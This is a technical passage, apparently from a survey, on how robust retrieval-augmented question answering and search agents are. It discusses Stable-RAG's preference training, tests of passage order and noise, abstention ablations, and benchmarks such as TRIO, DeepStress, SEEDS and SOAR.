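Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

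Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a copy from before training, and β is 0.4. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Ines Calder" and halves that of "Tomas Reeve", the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.45.

The paper compared the trained Llama-3-8B with other methods on ranked and shuffled passages. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on the reference answer, or on "I don't know" if no passage contained it. Pos2Distill trains a model to do as well with evidence in an unfavourable position as in a favourable one. The table gives the accuracy on Natural Questions with ranked passages, then the points lost after shuffling:

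| Method | Ranked accuracy, Natural Questions | Loss, Natural Questions | Loss, TriviaQA | Loss, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.10 | 5.67 | 2.33 | 4.77 |
| Pos2Distill | 44.58 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Stable-RAG | 48.14 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Stable-RAG's main advantage over Pos2Distill is accuracy. On Natural Questions, the accuracy they lose to shuffling differs by only one or two questions out of about 3,600, and on HotpotQA Pos2Distill lost less. The larger gap, a loss of 0.91 points for Stable-RAG against 5.67 for ordinary fine-tuning, may partly reflect a weak baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning gave lower average accuracy than the untrained model, and Ma and colleagues found that training on ranked passages can create a position bias. The shuffling comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the original sensitivity Stable-RAG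 removed.

The perturbation success rates do include the untrained model. With the gold passage first, the rate fell from 50.8% to 28.3% after training. With the gold passage last, it fell only from 84.4% to 73.0%, and the rate for Pos2Distill was 73.2%. If these rates are shares of questions with at least one failure, as the earlier comparison suggested, most questions still had a harmful order after training.

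Ordinary DPO on the same model explains part of Stable-RAG's accuracy gain. On Natural Questions with the same retriever, plain RAG scored 40.75%, ordinary DPO 44.76% and Stable-RAG 48.14%, so using different document orders accounts for a little under half of the improvement. Stable-RAG scored about a point lower than ordinary DPO in one of their six comparisons, on HotpotQA. Its average gain over plain RAG was smaller for Qwen3-8B (2.2 points) than for Llama-3-8B (6.7 points).

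Most of the computation goes into preparing the training data. With 120 orders for each of 15,000 training questions, the model must run 1.8 million times, although most runs stop before it writes anything. Training took about two hours per pass through the data on two graphics processors. Writing answers for all 120 orders would have raised Llama's average accuracy by only half a point more, so clustering seems a good way to save computation. Once trained, the model needs only one run per question, which is a clear advantage over voting. But ten passages have far too many orders to run them all, so the method would have to sample them.

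### What teaching abstention adds

If training only rewarded consistent answers, a model could learn to give the same answer whether or not the evidence was there. The "I don't know" pairs discourage this by teaching it to respond differently when the answer is missing. *Stable-RAG* tested their effect by leaving out one or more kinds of pair. The last column gives the share of abstentions on 1,000 questions that had no evidence and that the original model couldn't answer, so the ideal is 100%:

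| Pairs used in training | Average accuracy | Abstention without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers only | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixed, and all wrong with the answer present | 52.1% | 0.5% |
| Mixed, and all wrong with the answer missing | 50.9% | 17.3% |
| All three kinds | 53.0% | 21.8% |
| All wrong only, with the answer present or missing | 42.5% | 35.1% |

Adding the abstention pairs to the other two kinds raised abstention from 0.5% to 21.8% without lowering accuracy, but the model still answered almost four in five of the questions it should have declined. Leaving out the mixed pairs gave the most abstention but lowered accuracy by more than ten points, perhaps because the model also declined questions it could have answered.

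The mixed pairs may weaken reliance on the passages, because the rules for building them don't require any passage to contain the correct answer. If the model sometimes gives the correct answer from memory and sometimes gives a distractor's answer, training rewards the remembered answer even though the passages don't support it. This would help on trivia questions, as training on hard distractors did, but could make the model less likely to use a changed fact from the passages. The paper's main experiments didn't alter any facts. Replacing Calder with the invented Nora Feld in A and C, then comparing the model's answers before and after training, would test this directly.

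### When the model can search again

A search agent can recover from a bad result by searching again if it detects that something is missing. Suppose a user asks where the current director of the Velmora Observatory studied, and the first search returns only passage B. If the agent flags the 2017 date, it could search for "Velmora Observatory director 2025" and find Calder.

The agent could also search for "Tomas Reeve education", find an accurate biography of Reeve, and give a well-sourced answer about the wrong person. Later evidence can therefore make an early mistake look more convincing.

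Extra searching seems to fail more often than it recovers missing documents. *Harness-Search* (2026) describes a system in which an auditor can reject an agent's decision to stop. The auditor did so 1,667 times when gold documents were still missing, and further searching found at least one new gold document in 347 of those cases (21%). Removing the auditor lowered recall by 5.74 points, so the extra searches were worthwhile on average.

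*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that success depends heavily on finding the evidence. On 366 questions where only some agents found gold evidence, those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. When agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average. Long searches are probably more a sign of difficulty than a cause of failure, but a larger search budget doesn't guarantee recovery.

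### Noise tests of search agents

*TRIO* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides question answering between three separately trained models. One writes search queries, one judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and one answers. In one example, the question was how many games teams play in the league that Barcelona won in 1948 and 1949. The first search returned pages about Barcelona but not the league's rules. The second model classified this evidence as insufficient, the next query was "La Liga", and the system then correctly answered 38.

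The team tested what happens when one or three of the top five passages are replaced with passages ranked 998th to 1,000th. They compared TRIO with other systems, including Search-R1, a single model that learned to search and answer through reinforcement learning. The exact-match scores were:

| System and question set | No replacement | One replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, MuSiQue | 0.1836 | 0.1531 | 0.0144 |
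| TRIO-8B, MuSiQue | 0.1857 | 0.1708 | 0.1348 |
| Search-R1, Bamboogle | 0.4640 | 0.1920 | 0.1600 |
| TRIO-8B, Bamboogle | 0.4960 | 0.4560 | 0.4000 |

Between one and three replacements, Search-R1's score fell sharply on MuSiQue but hardly changed on Bamboogle, another set of questions that need several facts. This comparison understates the loss on Bamboogle, most of which came with the first replacement. Bamboogle is also small, with scores consistent with 125 questions, so the fall from 0.192 to 0.160 is only four answers. Another system in the test gained five answers when the noise increased.

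Passages from so far down the ranking should be easy to ignore, so losing gold passages probably did more damage than adding noise. If the replaced positions were random and a question needed one gold passage from each of two searches, both passages would remain 64% of the time with one replacement and 16% with three. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 kept 83% of its original score with one replacement and 8% with three, while TRIO-8B kept 92% and 73%. TRIO-8B's results are much better than this rough estimate, as expected if further searches recover missing evidence. But the paper doesn't specify which positions were replaced, and if they were usually the lowest-ranked ones, fewer gold passages were lost than the estimate assumes.

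Ren and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. That may be true, but Search-R1's score of 0.0144 is so low that the model may also have failed to finish some searches or to answer in the required format. Counting unfinished replies would settle this.

TRIO's advantage may also come from its answering model. Replacing that model with an untrained one lowered the clean MuSiQue score from 0.1857 to 0.1051, while replacing the judge lowered it only to 0.1593. More searching did not help by itself. Scores stayed between 0.1531 and 0.1585 when the number of rounds was fixed at any value from one to five. Letting the judge decide when to stop gave the best result.

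The judge's training data labelled evidence as sufficient if the answering model got the question right in all 16 attempts. A model that could answer without the evidence would pass this test with any passages, so the judge may learn to stop when the model is confident instead of when the evidence is complete.

TRIO-8B took about 80 seconds per 100 questions, slightly less than Search-R1 but almost four times as long as a simpler system that alternates between retrieving and answering. Its three models need about 60 gigabytes of memory, and training them took 93 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

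*DeepStress* (2026) lowered document quality from 100% to 0% and measured both accuracy and a reliability score that gives agents credit for declining to answer. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.35 and its reliability score from 0.80 to 0.37, so it mostly gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell almost as far, from 0.83 to 0.41, but its reliability score stayed about the same because it abstained more often. Its searches also cost 3.5 times as much when the documents were bad.

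Letting an agent choose which documents to open may limit the damage from distractors. In *SEEDS* (2026), the agent reads short previews of the search results and opens only some of the documents. The experimenters replaced up to 80% of the documents that lacked the answer with others on the same topic, but always left the answer in place. Agents that took the top few results did worse, while SEEDS scored 1.3 points higher than with the original results. However, the replacements came from further down the ranking, so they may have been less misleading than the documents they displaced. The experimenters also did not test what happens when the answer is missing.

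*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests whether an agent fails to find a page, open it or use it, which an overall score can't show. It compares ordinary searches with two kinds of help. In one, the gold page appears at the top of the first results, but the agent still has to open it. In the other, the agent receives a decisive passage at the start. If only the passage raises accuracy, the agent probably isn't opening the right page. Some agents also receive a wrong hint, to test whether they abandon a mistaken answer when given good evidence.

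Training agents on misleading evidence can make them less willing to use any evidence. *SOAR* (2026) replaced correct search results with misleading ones in part of the training data. With this training, Search-R1's rate of fabricated answers rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, which *SOAR* attributes to a learned distrust of outside sources. SOAR's own method, which takes the source of information into account when rewarding the agent, limited the increase to 0.3 points. General distrust would therefore be a poor remedy for the high misleading rates of search agents in *RAG-Stress*, because an agent that distrusts every document would reject passage A along with passage B.
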